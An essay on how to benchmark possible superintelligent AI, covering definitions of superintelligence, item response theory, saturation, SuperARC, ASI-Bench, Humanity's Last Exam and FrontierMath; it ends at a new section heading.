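# Benchmarks for Artificial Superintelligence: Testing Systems That May Outscore the People Who Write the Tests

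## What a test item measures and when it stops measuring

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. An item is one task together with the rule for marking it. The answer key contains the answers that the test writers consider correct, and a system's score is usually the share of items on which its answer matches the key. Companies publish these scores when they launch a model, and lawmakers have started to draft testing programmes that would depend on similar scores.

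The format comes from school examinations, where the person who writes the test nearly always knows more than the person who takes it. With AI, we can no longer assume this. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces how mathematics tests went in about five years from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems, and then to research-level questions that take an expert days of work. Each generation of tests became too easy sooner than the one before it. A test's ceiling is the level of ability above which it no longer distinguishes between test-takers, and a benchmark is saturated when the best systems come so close to solving it that it no longer separates them.

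Whether a written test can measure a system that outscores the people who wrote it depends partly on how far above them the system is supposed to be. Published definitions of superintelligence disagree on this.

### Where the bar for superintelligence sits

Here, artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts across nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in the late 1990s in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, describing an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists, among other definitions, a later and often repeated wording that compares the machine with "humans" and omits "best". This difference greatly affects whom test designers need to recruit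 for the comparison group.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve the term ASI for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make humans more capable, and humans with unlimited tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

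American legislators have proposed a lower performance bar. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, requires only that a system "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It also requires long autonomous operation and a potential capacity for self-modification that could plausibly circumvent human control, neither of which has much to do with test scores. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, lowers the performance bar further, to "a broad range" of domains. Alternatively, a system qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Being superhuman in many respects could arguably be enough to meet the Sanders and Casar definition.

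A tester could check the performance clause of either bill by giving the same items to people and to the system, but somebody would first have to decide which people. Bostrom's definition calls for the best people in each field. Nobody can have ten thousand experts work on a test for ten years to get a human score, so a claim to have met the DeepMind bar would have to rest on an estimate of what those experts would have achieved.

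### How much one item tells

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out the common two-parameter version, which gives the chance P that a test-taker passes an item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

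Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a pass is one half. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, the degree to which stronger test-takers pass it more often than weaker ones. The larger a is, the more abruptly the chance climbs from near 0 to near 1 as ability rises above b. The chance depends on θ and b only through their difference, so the scale has no natural zero, and "ability 4" has no meaning until someone defines the zero point.

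From the same model comes a measure of how much a single response tells about the ability of the system that gave it. Statisticians call it the item's information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The product P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a pass, is largest, at one quarter, when P is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as a pass or a failure becomes certain. If a system is already certain to pass an item, seeing it pass adds no information about its ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that one item carries 88% less information at an ability of −1.0, roughly the level of Magistral and Grok-3, than at an ability closer to the item's difficulty.

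Suppose a tester wants to separate two systems, of ability 4 and 5, using items with a = 1. On items of difficulty 0, the formula gives expected scores of 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap of 0.0113. The standard error of the gap between two scores p and q on n items is the square root of (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))/n, and for these scores the numerator is 0.0243. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the tester needs 4 × 0.0243 / 0.0113², or about 760 items. The number needed is very different at other difficulties.

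| Item difficulty | Score at ability 4 | Score at ability 5 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 760 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | about 117 |
| 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | about 31 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 11.9% | about 117 |
| 9 | 0.7% | 1.8% | about 760 |

Thirty-one well-targeted items distinguish the two systems as well as 760 easy ones. The table is symmetrical, so items far above both systems' ability are as uninformative as items equally far below it. The easy test is also vulnerable to errors in its answer key. The weaker system would fail about 14 of the 760 items and the stronger about 5, so the comparison depends on about nine answers, and a dozen wrong entries in the key could obscure the difference.

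Two standard errors is also a lenient target. If the true gap is exactly that wide, the observed gap will fall below that threshold by chance in about half of all runs. Detecting the gap in four runs out of five requires roughly twice as many items in every row.

Raising the discrimination of the items, a, does not rescue an easy test. With a = 2 instead of 1, seven or eight items of difficulty 4.5 are enough to tell the two strong systems apart. At difficulty 0, however, the number needed rises to about 18,000, because both systems pass the items even more reliably. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports a milder form of this for HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, where higher discrimination adds a great deal of information when an item's difficulty is near the model's ability and only a little when it is far away.

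All of this assumes that a and b are known. In practice, testers estimate them from the responses of many test-takers, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that tens or hundreds of distinct models give much less precise estimates than the large human samples used for conventional examinations. If no system has yet passed an item, testers can put only a lower bound on its difficulty, and these are the items that a test of superintelligence needs most. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on an approach in which a language model reads each item against a written rubric and assigns its difficulty without reference to who passed it. This removes the dependence on a population of test-takers, but it makes the scale depend on how well the model understands items that may be beyond it.

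The two-parameter model also makes the strong assumption that a higher θ always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give a case where this fails. A system choosing between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 can go wrong by being too reckless or too cautious, and neither error comes from a lack of ability. A single θ is also a poor description of a system that is brilliant at algebra and poor at planning. The item counts above are best used to compare relative sizes, and the differences are large enough to remain even if the model fits fairly poorly.

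### Ceiling and saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically alike and their scores are approaching the highest that the benchmark appears to allow. If the top systems are alike but well short of that level, they call it stagnation. A cluster of systems at 30% may mean that the items are defective, or that every current system lacks a skill that the next one will have. They rightly reject the common practice of calling a benchmark finished when a system reaches the human score, because the test still works if systems that beat that score differ measurably from each other.

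Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computing exp(−R²). The result is near 0 when the top scores are well apart and 1 when they are indistinguishable. They class 0.7 or above as high or very high saturation, and 29 of 60 text benchmarks fell in that range.

That figure deserves some caution because the index measures only whether the leading systems perform alike, so a stagnant benchmark and a saturated one can get the same value. The index also depends heavily on how it accounts for test size. It uses the square root of the number of items, where the ordinary formula uses the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. If the two systems from the worked example were the best and fifth-best on 760 items of difficulty 0, the index would be about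 0.87 ("high"), while the ordinary formula would give 0.02 ("low"). Akhtar and colleagues tested the same switch on their real data and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends mostly on where the boundaries between classes are set.

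They also find that larger test sets are less saturated, as the item counts would suggest, but part of this association arises because the saturation index is calculated partly from test set size. Saturation is more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two (42.9%), though the trend with age is not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to support a conclusion.

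People also take a missing score as a sign that a benchmark is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination on which several leading models had passed 90%, or on the mathematics set MATH-500. Saturation is the likely reason, but a developer can also leave out a benchmark because it costs too much to run or because the score is unflattering, and readers can't tell which from the omission alone.

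### How an author writes above her own level

The two-parameter formula has no term for the person who wrote the item. An item needs a correct key and a difficulty near the abilities being compared. The writer does not have to be able to answer it unprepared and within the time limit, but does need another way to know the answer.

The simplest way for an author to test a system that may outscore her is to spend more time on each item than the system gets to answer it. She can work for months on an item that the system must answer in an hour. Marro and colleagues mention that research mathematicians spent months producing the few hundred research-level problems in FrontierMath. The advantage depends on the ratio between the author's time and the system's, which is shrinking because software runs faster on better hardware and can work in many copies at once. A few months of one author's work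 would give no advantage against the kind of ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, which outdoes a decade of work by a whole research field. Authors with more time may also be tempted to make problems longer, and Marro and colleagues warn that added length or complexity often introduces ambiguity faster than real difficulty.

An item writer can also use a result that nobody has published, such as a lemma she has proved or a recent measurement. A system cannot have memorised it, so a correct answer shows that the system worked it out. Such an item stops being useful when the answer does not follow from anything in the question. No amount of intelligence would let a system work out what number the writer is thinking of, and asking for an unpublished measurement that no theory predicts is not much better. These items are also scarce, because the supply grows only as fast as research does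 and each result loses its value for testing once it is published. If the writer is the only person who has checked the lemma, the answer key is only as reliable as her check.

A test writer can also start from the solution and work backwards to the problem. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Differentiating a complicated function is also easy, but integrating the result is often hard. This method gives her a sound answer key with almost no effort, but the problem may not be difficult, because the system may find a shortcut she never noticed. If the primes are large enough, no system can factor the product, so every system fails and the item carries no information. An item between these extremes may well separate systems by how much computing they can use, which is a poor measure of reasoning. The method also requires a domain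 with exact rules. Marro and colleagues raise the same objection to procedural generation, in which a program produces the problems. They say it works where there is a formal specification but scales badly to open-ended reasoning.

Finally, she can work with colleagues. A virologist and a number theorist may easily handle a problem together that neither could handle alone. Pooling expertise is probably the most underrated of these resources, since no individual has to be close to the system's level in more than one subject. It runs into practical limits before theoretical ones. The best experts are few, and Marro and colleagues note that crowdsourcing, which worked well for labelling photographs, breaks down when the expertise is rare and nobody can check the quality of the contributions. Each specialist can vouch for her own part of a joint item, but someone still has to vouch for how the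 parts fit together.

### The four conditions of the post-comprehension regime

Marro and colleagues call the state in which these resources give out the "post-comprehension regime". They define it as a situation in which current methods of benchmarking cannot measure significant improvement in the leading models, and in which one or more of these conditions hold:

- Humans cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
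- True answers are unavailable, because humans cannot practically verify even an answer that a model proposes.
- Humans cannot evaluate a whole solution.
- Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because humans cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or ill-posed one.

The definition is loose because it requires only "one or more" of the conditions. A field where experts write excellent questions but cannot grade fifty-page answers would qualify, and so would a field with perfect grading and no new questions. The paper's account of the timing also varies. According to the abstract, these things will become harder if frontier models keep improving. According to the introduction, the shift is already under way, and humans can no longer reliably generate verified, challenging questions. The appendix argues only that each condition is likely to hold as AI advances, and this is the version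 the evidence supports.

People have observed that question sets saturate quickly and that new ones cost more. Marro and colleagues cite Grok-3, which scored 93.3% on the AIME 2025 problems when they were released. However, AIME is a contest for school pupils, and its problems were not written to defeat an AI. A saturated set does not show that people can no longer write harder questions. To establish the first condition, that experts can no longer write discriminating items, someone would have to report a well-funded attempt by strong experts that failed, and the paper reports none. For now the condition is a prediction, and the evidence for it is that costs are rising.

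The claim that true answers will be unavailable is also a prediction, at least for questions whose writers start with a known answer. A formal proof is written so that a program such as Lean can check every line. If an AI writes a formal proof too long for people to read, they need to trust only the checking program and the formal statement of the problem. The paper's argument is therefore weak where Marro and colleagues object that people would have to trust the AI they meant to test. Their other objections are stronger. The formal statement may not capture the intended question, and much of what a superintelligence test would cover cannot be formalised.

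Evaluating whole solutions is already difficult in some cases. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean. No journal has enough referees to read such a batch promptly. But this shortage would exist even if a good mathematician could understand every proof, so it does not yet show that people can no longer judge whole solutions.

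Of the conditions, confusing difficulty with defects has the strongest case for having been observed, though in a mild form. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding about SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. Many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that reject working solutions, so defective tests had made the tasks look difficult. But this was ordinary software, which human programmers understand well, and people found the faults once they looked. The condition Marro and colleagues describe requires that people look and still be unable to tell whether a task is difficult or defective.

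Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot study superhuman evaluation directly. Their experiment tests a substitute for the answer key, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, in which an answer is accepted until a rival proves it wrong. The sample questions they print include graduate coursework problems, such as finding the genus of a plane curve or the entropy of a map on the torus. Human adjudicators with master's degrees or doctorates settled the disputed claims in about 90 hours of work. To approximate superhuman evaluation, the researchers use weak models in place of future humans and check whether the weak models' verdicts on stronger models agree with those of people.

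## Choosing what a superintelligence test should measure

Well-targeted items with a flawless answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Anyone who wants to show that a system is superintelligent must first decide which claim the score should support, because "superintelligent" is too vague a term to write test items from.

The same evidence can lead to different verdicts about an AI system, depending on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows this for a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The paper considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass under definitions based on task performance, but it fails under definitions based on a profile of mental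 abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It can't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI is replacing workers. One person chose and applied the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry little weight today. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also leaves open which tasks count, and how much time and help each side gets.

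A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

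A high score on an expert examination such as Humanity's Last Exam is evidence that a system can answer closed questions whose answers specialists already know. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) quotes the exam's creators as saying that high accuracy would not by itself suggest that a system can do autonomous research. Supporting a broader claim requires different tasks. Two benchmarks published in 2026 that explicitly target superintelligence made opposite choices. SuperARC drops human subject matter and requires systems to find the rule behind a string of digits, while ASI-Bench requires them to carry out whole research projects.

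### SuperARC and compression

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026) starts from algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, even though they show no statistical pattern. A long run of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

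Prediction links compression to ability. If a predictor gives the correct next digit a probability of p, a coder can store that digit in −log₂ p bits. At p = 0.9 this is about 0.15 bits, so 100 binary digits fit into roughly 15 bits, whereas random guessing (p = 0.5) takes 100 bits. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues prove an equivalence between prediction and compression over programs. They argue that a system that finds a short program for its observations has understood them in at least one sense.

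No program can compute K(x) for every string, so they estimate it. For short strings they use the Coding Theorem Method (CTM), which runs a very large number of small programs and counts how often each string comes out. A string with frequency P gets an estimated complexity of −log₂ P, so if one program in 1,024 prints it, the estimate is 10 bits. For longer strings they use the Block Decomposition Method (BDM), which cuts the string into blocks and adds up their complexities:

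BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(xᵢ) + log₂ mᵢ)

The sum runs over the distinct blocks xᵢ, and mᵢ is the number of times each one appears. Eight copies of a block therefore add the complexity of one block plus 3 bits to the total.

The scored version of the test, SuperARC-seq, works like this:

1. The testers take 100 short binary strings. The binary strings in the study are either random or "climbers", which are much longer than other strings of about the same estimated complexity and so must have a strong internal pattern.
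2. They ask a model for a formula that reproduces each string, using the plainest possible prompt and no worked examples.
3. They run the formula and mark it wrong if its output differs from the string.
4. They sort the correct answers into copies, which simply print the string, position lists, which say where the 1s fall, and genuine formulas, which do neither.
5. They compare the complexity of each formula with that of its string and combine the results into one score.

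The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of strings that the model answered with genuine formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ measures compression for that type of answer. It comes from the ratio of the string's complexity to the formula's, both scaled for length, which a function called the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. A perfect system would score 1.

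| Model | Genuine formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models tested, including ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, got every string wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on human exams.

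The scores only weakly support that conclusion. A copy counts as a correct answer, and GPT-4o mini produced 100 of them. It is hard to believe that ChatGPT-5.2 cannot copy a short string. The newer models may have tried to find real formulas and failed, or they may have answered in a form that the marking program could not read. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues resampled the strings and found that the scores barely changed, but this only checks whether the choice of strings mattered, not whether there was a problem with the prompt or the marking. The test also cannot rank the 15 systems that tied at zero.

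### Whether SuperARC is free of human assumptions

King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the work, presents SuperARC as a test that does not rely on human-focused assumptions. This is true of the answer key, since no expert has to know the answer, a program can easily produce new strings, and running the formula shows whether it is correct. That is a considerable advantage in a test of systems that may outscore the people who write it.

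The scoring, however, depends on many human choices. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues picked the weights 1, 1/10 and 1/100 because they wanted to favour genuine formulas. An earlier step in their derivation weights all correct answers equally, which would give GPT-4o mini's copies 0.762 and ChatGPT-4.5's position lists 0.419, reversing their order in the table. A formula exactly as complex as its string scores tanh(1), or 0.762, so a model can get about three quarters of the compression credit without compressing anything. Claude 3.5's six genuine formulas avoid copying but don't compress anything either, since their δ of 0.449 corresponds to formulas roughly twice as complex as their strings on the scaled measure.

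The weights also penalise the right answer to some items. Fewer than one in 512 binary strings of a given length has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Copying a random string is therefore close to the best anyone can do, but it earns at most a hundredth of full credit.

The choice of programming language also matters, because switching languages can change K(x) by up to a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for very long strings but can be much larger than the complexity of a short one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with BDM, where different block sizes can rank the same strings differently. They reply that the models fail so broadly that fine distinctions in complexity do not affect their conclusions. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models did badly, but it gives less support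 to the ranking of the models.

The researchers also tested the models on 90 integer sequences. The models scored much higher on these, but the researchers left the scores out of the main results, arguing that the models had memorised familiar sequences. That may be right, but language models also see integers far more often than bare binary strings and may reason about them better. Testing the models on integer sequences made from newly generated random rules would help to tell the two explanations apart.

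CTM/BDM tops SuperARC's published ranking with a score of 1.000, alongside AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that nobody can build in full. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues present both as examples of superintelligence and say that CTM/BDM excels "by design". BDM also supplies the test's measure of complexity, so a method that searches for programs with low complexity on that measure starts with an enormous advantage. If a search through small programs can earn a perfect score, a perfect score cannot show that a system is superintelligent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that a system could excel at SuperARC while lacking common sense, social intelligence and goal-directed behaviour.

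A more modest claim would be that success on short strings predicts useful ability. The theorem does not establish this, because it concerns compression over all possible programs, whereas CTM is practical only for small ones and BDM falls back on ordinary statistics over long distances. It would help to show that systems with higher SuperARC scores also do better at other demanding work. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues instead report that scores on human benchmarks rose from ChatGPT-4.5 to ChatGPT-5 while the SuperARC score fell. They take this as a sign that SuperARC captures something more fundamental, but the same pattern would appear if it captured a narrow skill that matters little elsewhere.

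### ASI-Bench and the withdrawal of guidance

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), released in August, tests AI systems on work that a scientist would recognise, with 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and chemistry to medicine and robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building it, or about 517 per project. The hours are better evidence of care than of difficulty, because they include sifting more than 1,300 initial ideas and making over 2,000 revisions. On average, the AI systems spent between 38 and 50 minutes on a project. The review was less independent than its scale suggests, because 18 of the 23 named reviewers had also written projects for the benchmark.

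Each project comes in four versions that differ only in how much guidance the system receives. In the example Zhou and colleagues give, the system gets measurements of a field that changes over time across a two-dimensional surface and must predict the field's later state.

- B1 supplies the governing equation and a numerical recipe for solving it, formula by formula.
- B2 describes the type of equation and names some suitable families of methods.
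- B3 gives only the data, the goal and the required outputs.
- B4 adds distractions to B3, including unrelated equations, mistaken hunches from a colleague and chatter about sports.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Guidance | Mean of 18 configurations | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Claude Opus 5 |
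|---|---|---|---|
| B1: full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 | 72.29 |
| B2: method in outline | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| B3: goal and data | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| B4: goal, data and distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

The Claude figures come from a single run, and the rest of the table from three runs per configuration. Removing the step-by-step procedure lowers scores by about 22 points on average, and removing the outline of the method as well lowers them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, and that choosing the method matters much less. GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher without the outline than with it, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

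The B4 result is harder to interpret. The distractions made no difference on average, perhaps because the systems can ignore irrelevant material, or perhaps because some of the material was relevant. In the printed example, the distracting text mentions exponential integrators and pseudospectral solvers, the main ingredients of the recipe in B1. If other projects are similar, B4 mixes hints with noise, and the two effects could cancel out.

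Changing the guidance a system receives also changes what can be concluded from its score. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) reuses the B3 projects but lets the system consult a simulated researcher who can pass on advice from B2. It warns that the resulting scores do not measure autonomous performance under the original B3 conditions, even though the goal, data and required outputs are the same.

### What a full score on ASI-Bench would show

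A future system that scored 100 on B3 would have carried out 60 substantial projects in 11 sciences without being told how, which no individual scientist could do. If it still took less than an hour per project, it would also be remarkably fast. This is the best argument for calling a full score superhuman, and it is a fairly good one for breadth and speed.

A full score is best read as evidence of competent, expert-level research in many fields at once. It would not show that the system does better research than the best specialist in any of the 11 fields. Every project needs a reference result that its author can generate with a script, and the system earns marks by meeting criteria built around that result. An answer far better than the reference could therefore receive the same full marks as one that only matches it.

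Zhou and colleagues give no score for human researchers on the B3 physics projects. A good physicist given a day might score 95 or 60, so nobody can say whether GPT-5.6 Sol's 51.60 is far below expert performance or close to it. Testers could have specialists attempt B3 under a stated time limit. They could also add projects that leave more room for high scorers to improve, such as predicting new measurements, where a more accurate model always earns a higher score.

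Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a standard and who stands to gain from its results, and both benchmarks give reason to ask. Apex Intelligence, which hosts the ASI-Bench code, describes itself as a laboratory building self-evolving AI for scientific discovery, the ability the benchmark is meant to reward. The senior author of *SuperARC*, Hector Zenil, founded a company that King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare, and he and his colleagues recommend combining language models with the methods that top their ranking. These interests are good reasons to want someone else to repeat the tests, though they don't make the results false.

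### Task performance and intelligence

A more general objection would apply even to a much better benchmark than either of these. According to the University of Sydney article, benchmarks measure task performance, not intelligence. A student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because in people the knowledge needed to pass carries over to the job. A language model that passes has shown only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. We cannot infer that it understands law or could advise a nervous client. On this view, rising scores show only that models are getting better at the kind of question in the test.

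One reply is that a score only has to predict how the system will perform on other tasks, not reveal intelligence in any deeper sense. A law firm can find out whether a system drafts sound contracts without settling whether it understands them. The Sydney article itself advises readers to write their own tests based on the work they need done, which makes sense only if performance on a test predicts performance at work.

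There is some evidence that test scores can predict performance on new tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates each task's demands and a system's abilities on 18 matching scales, then compares the two profiles to predict whether the system will succeed. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, its predictions were substantially better than those of the best rival method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated a few underlying capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results and used them to predict scores on held-out benchmarks. This also worked better than existing approaches.

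Kearns also found that, in simpler statistical models, the dominant "capability" was largely a stand-in for the size of the language model. Two benchmarks can predict each other well simply because larger models do better on both, even if neither is a good measure of the ability it is named after.

The reply is right in principle, but a test that predicts good work in people may not do so in machines, so testers have to check this separately for machines. This is particularly difficult for superintelligence, because researchers can check predictions only on existing systems and on tasks that somebody can mark, and must then extend the result to stronger systems and harder tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that predictions could be less accurate when the demands of the test items are badly matched to a system's abilities. A test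 whose items are all far too easy for a superintelligence would be an extreme case of this mismatch.

### Writing the claim down first

Testers can avoid many of these problems by writing a one-page description of the test before anyone drafts an item. Bean and colleagues recommend defining precisely what the test measures, stating what it excludes, and measuring any component abilities separately. For a superintelligence test, the page also needs a human comparison and a criterion for failure.

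1. **State the claim.** Name the system and its tools, the people it is up against, the tasks, the time limit and the margin. For example: "Given 24 hours and the same computers, system S builds more accurate models than the best of five leading specialists in at least nine of 11 sciences."
2. **State what the claim leaves out.** This one says nothing about law, persuasion or running a laboratory, so it covers only part of what superintelligence means here.
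3. **Choose outside evidence.** Pick some work that is not in the test, such as predicting the results of experiments still under way, and say how strongly the test score should predict success at it.
4. **Fix the supporting result.** Decide how large a lead S needs in each science, allowing for variation between runs, and have the specialists attempt the same items under the same conditions.
5. **Fix the refuting result.** If the specialists match or beat S in three or more sciences, the claim is false. If a simple search program scores as well as S, or if higher-scoring systems do no better on the outside work, the test is at fault and the claim remains open. Decide in advance how to treat unreadable answers and software crashes, so that nobody later counts them as a lack of ability.
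6. **Date the page and give a copy to someone with no stake in the result.** Any later change to the claim or the thresholds will then be visible.

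## Writing questions that strong systems still fail

Once testers have written down their claim, they need people who can write questions hard enough to test it. Humanity's Last Exam collected thousands of short questions from about a thousand experts across dozens of subjects. FrontierMath's organisers paid a much smaller group of mathematicians to write a few hundred problems.

### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

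The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The journal version that the two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, drops the word "final".

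Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. The prize money averaged $200 per question across the 2,500 public questions, but at least 1,950 of them won nothing, so for most contributors the reward was academic credit.

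Each contributor submitted a question, its answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, and their name and institution. The answer had to be short, easy to verify and clear enough for specialists to accept. A quick web search was not supposed to turn it up, so the question had to be original or combine published facts in a non-trivial way. Contributors could use their own unpublished research, but they could not submit open-ended questions or matters of opinion. About three quarters of the final questions require an exact answer, and the rest offer five or more choices. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script.

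The organisers gave each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before any reviewer read it. They also gave questions without images to two more versions of o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered it correctly, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Some of the attempts were probably revisions, since an author could change a question that the models had solved and try again.

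Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of the 13,000 questions one to three reviews, mainly to help its author make it more precise. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and trained reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a separate private set. After the release, the organisers looked for questions that a model could answer with a search tool but not without one. They checked these by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find online.

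### What a FrontierMath problem costs

The non-profit Epoch AI started FrontierMath in 2024 with funding from OpenAI, which has access to part of the problem set. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that over 70 mathematicians were involved. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days.

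The price of a problem rose steeply with its difficulty. A LessWrong commenter, flying buttress, recalled job advertisements in which Epoch AI offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality. This account is second-hand and may not match what authors received. For Tier 4, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. That is nearly 40 times the average prize money per public question in Humanity's Last Exam.

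Epoch AI finished Tier 4 at a two-day meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. It asked each participant to bring a problem that tested mastery of a technique from their own research. Participants then worked with colleagues from neighbouring fields on versions meant to resist the strategies current AI systems use, and judges assessed the results. The 30 mathematicians at the meeting found 10 problems that o4-mini could not solve, or one for every six expert-days, not counting preparation at home.

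A program can mark these problems because every answer is a definite mathematical object. The system under test may run code while it works. It then submits a short Python function that takes no input and must return the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, within 30 seconds. The system gets one point or nothing. The answers are also meant to be hard to guess. For example, the correct answer to one public problem, as originally worded, was 281718171540.

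A system can reach the correct number through a bad argument. For example, it might calculate a few small cases, spot a pattern and extend it without proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* objects that marking only the final answer conflicts with the value mathematics places on proof. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* is somewhat reassuring, since it reports that several mathematicians read the model's solutions and were mostly positive, though some found the explanations imprecise.

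*First Proof* (2026) points out that problems with automatically checkable answers are also suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding correct answers. The developer doesn't need the FrontierMath problems themselves. Any large supply of mathematics problems with checkable answers will do, so this format makes the test easier to train for.

### What filtering against models does to a test

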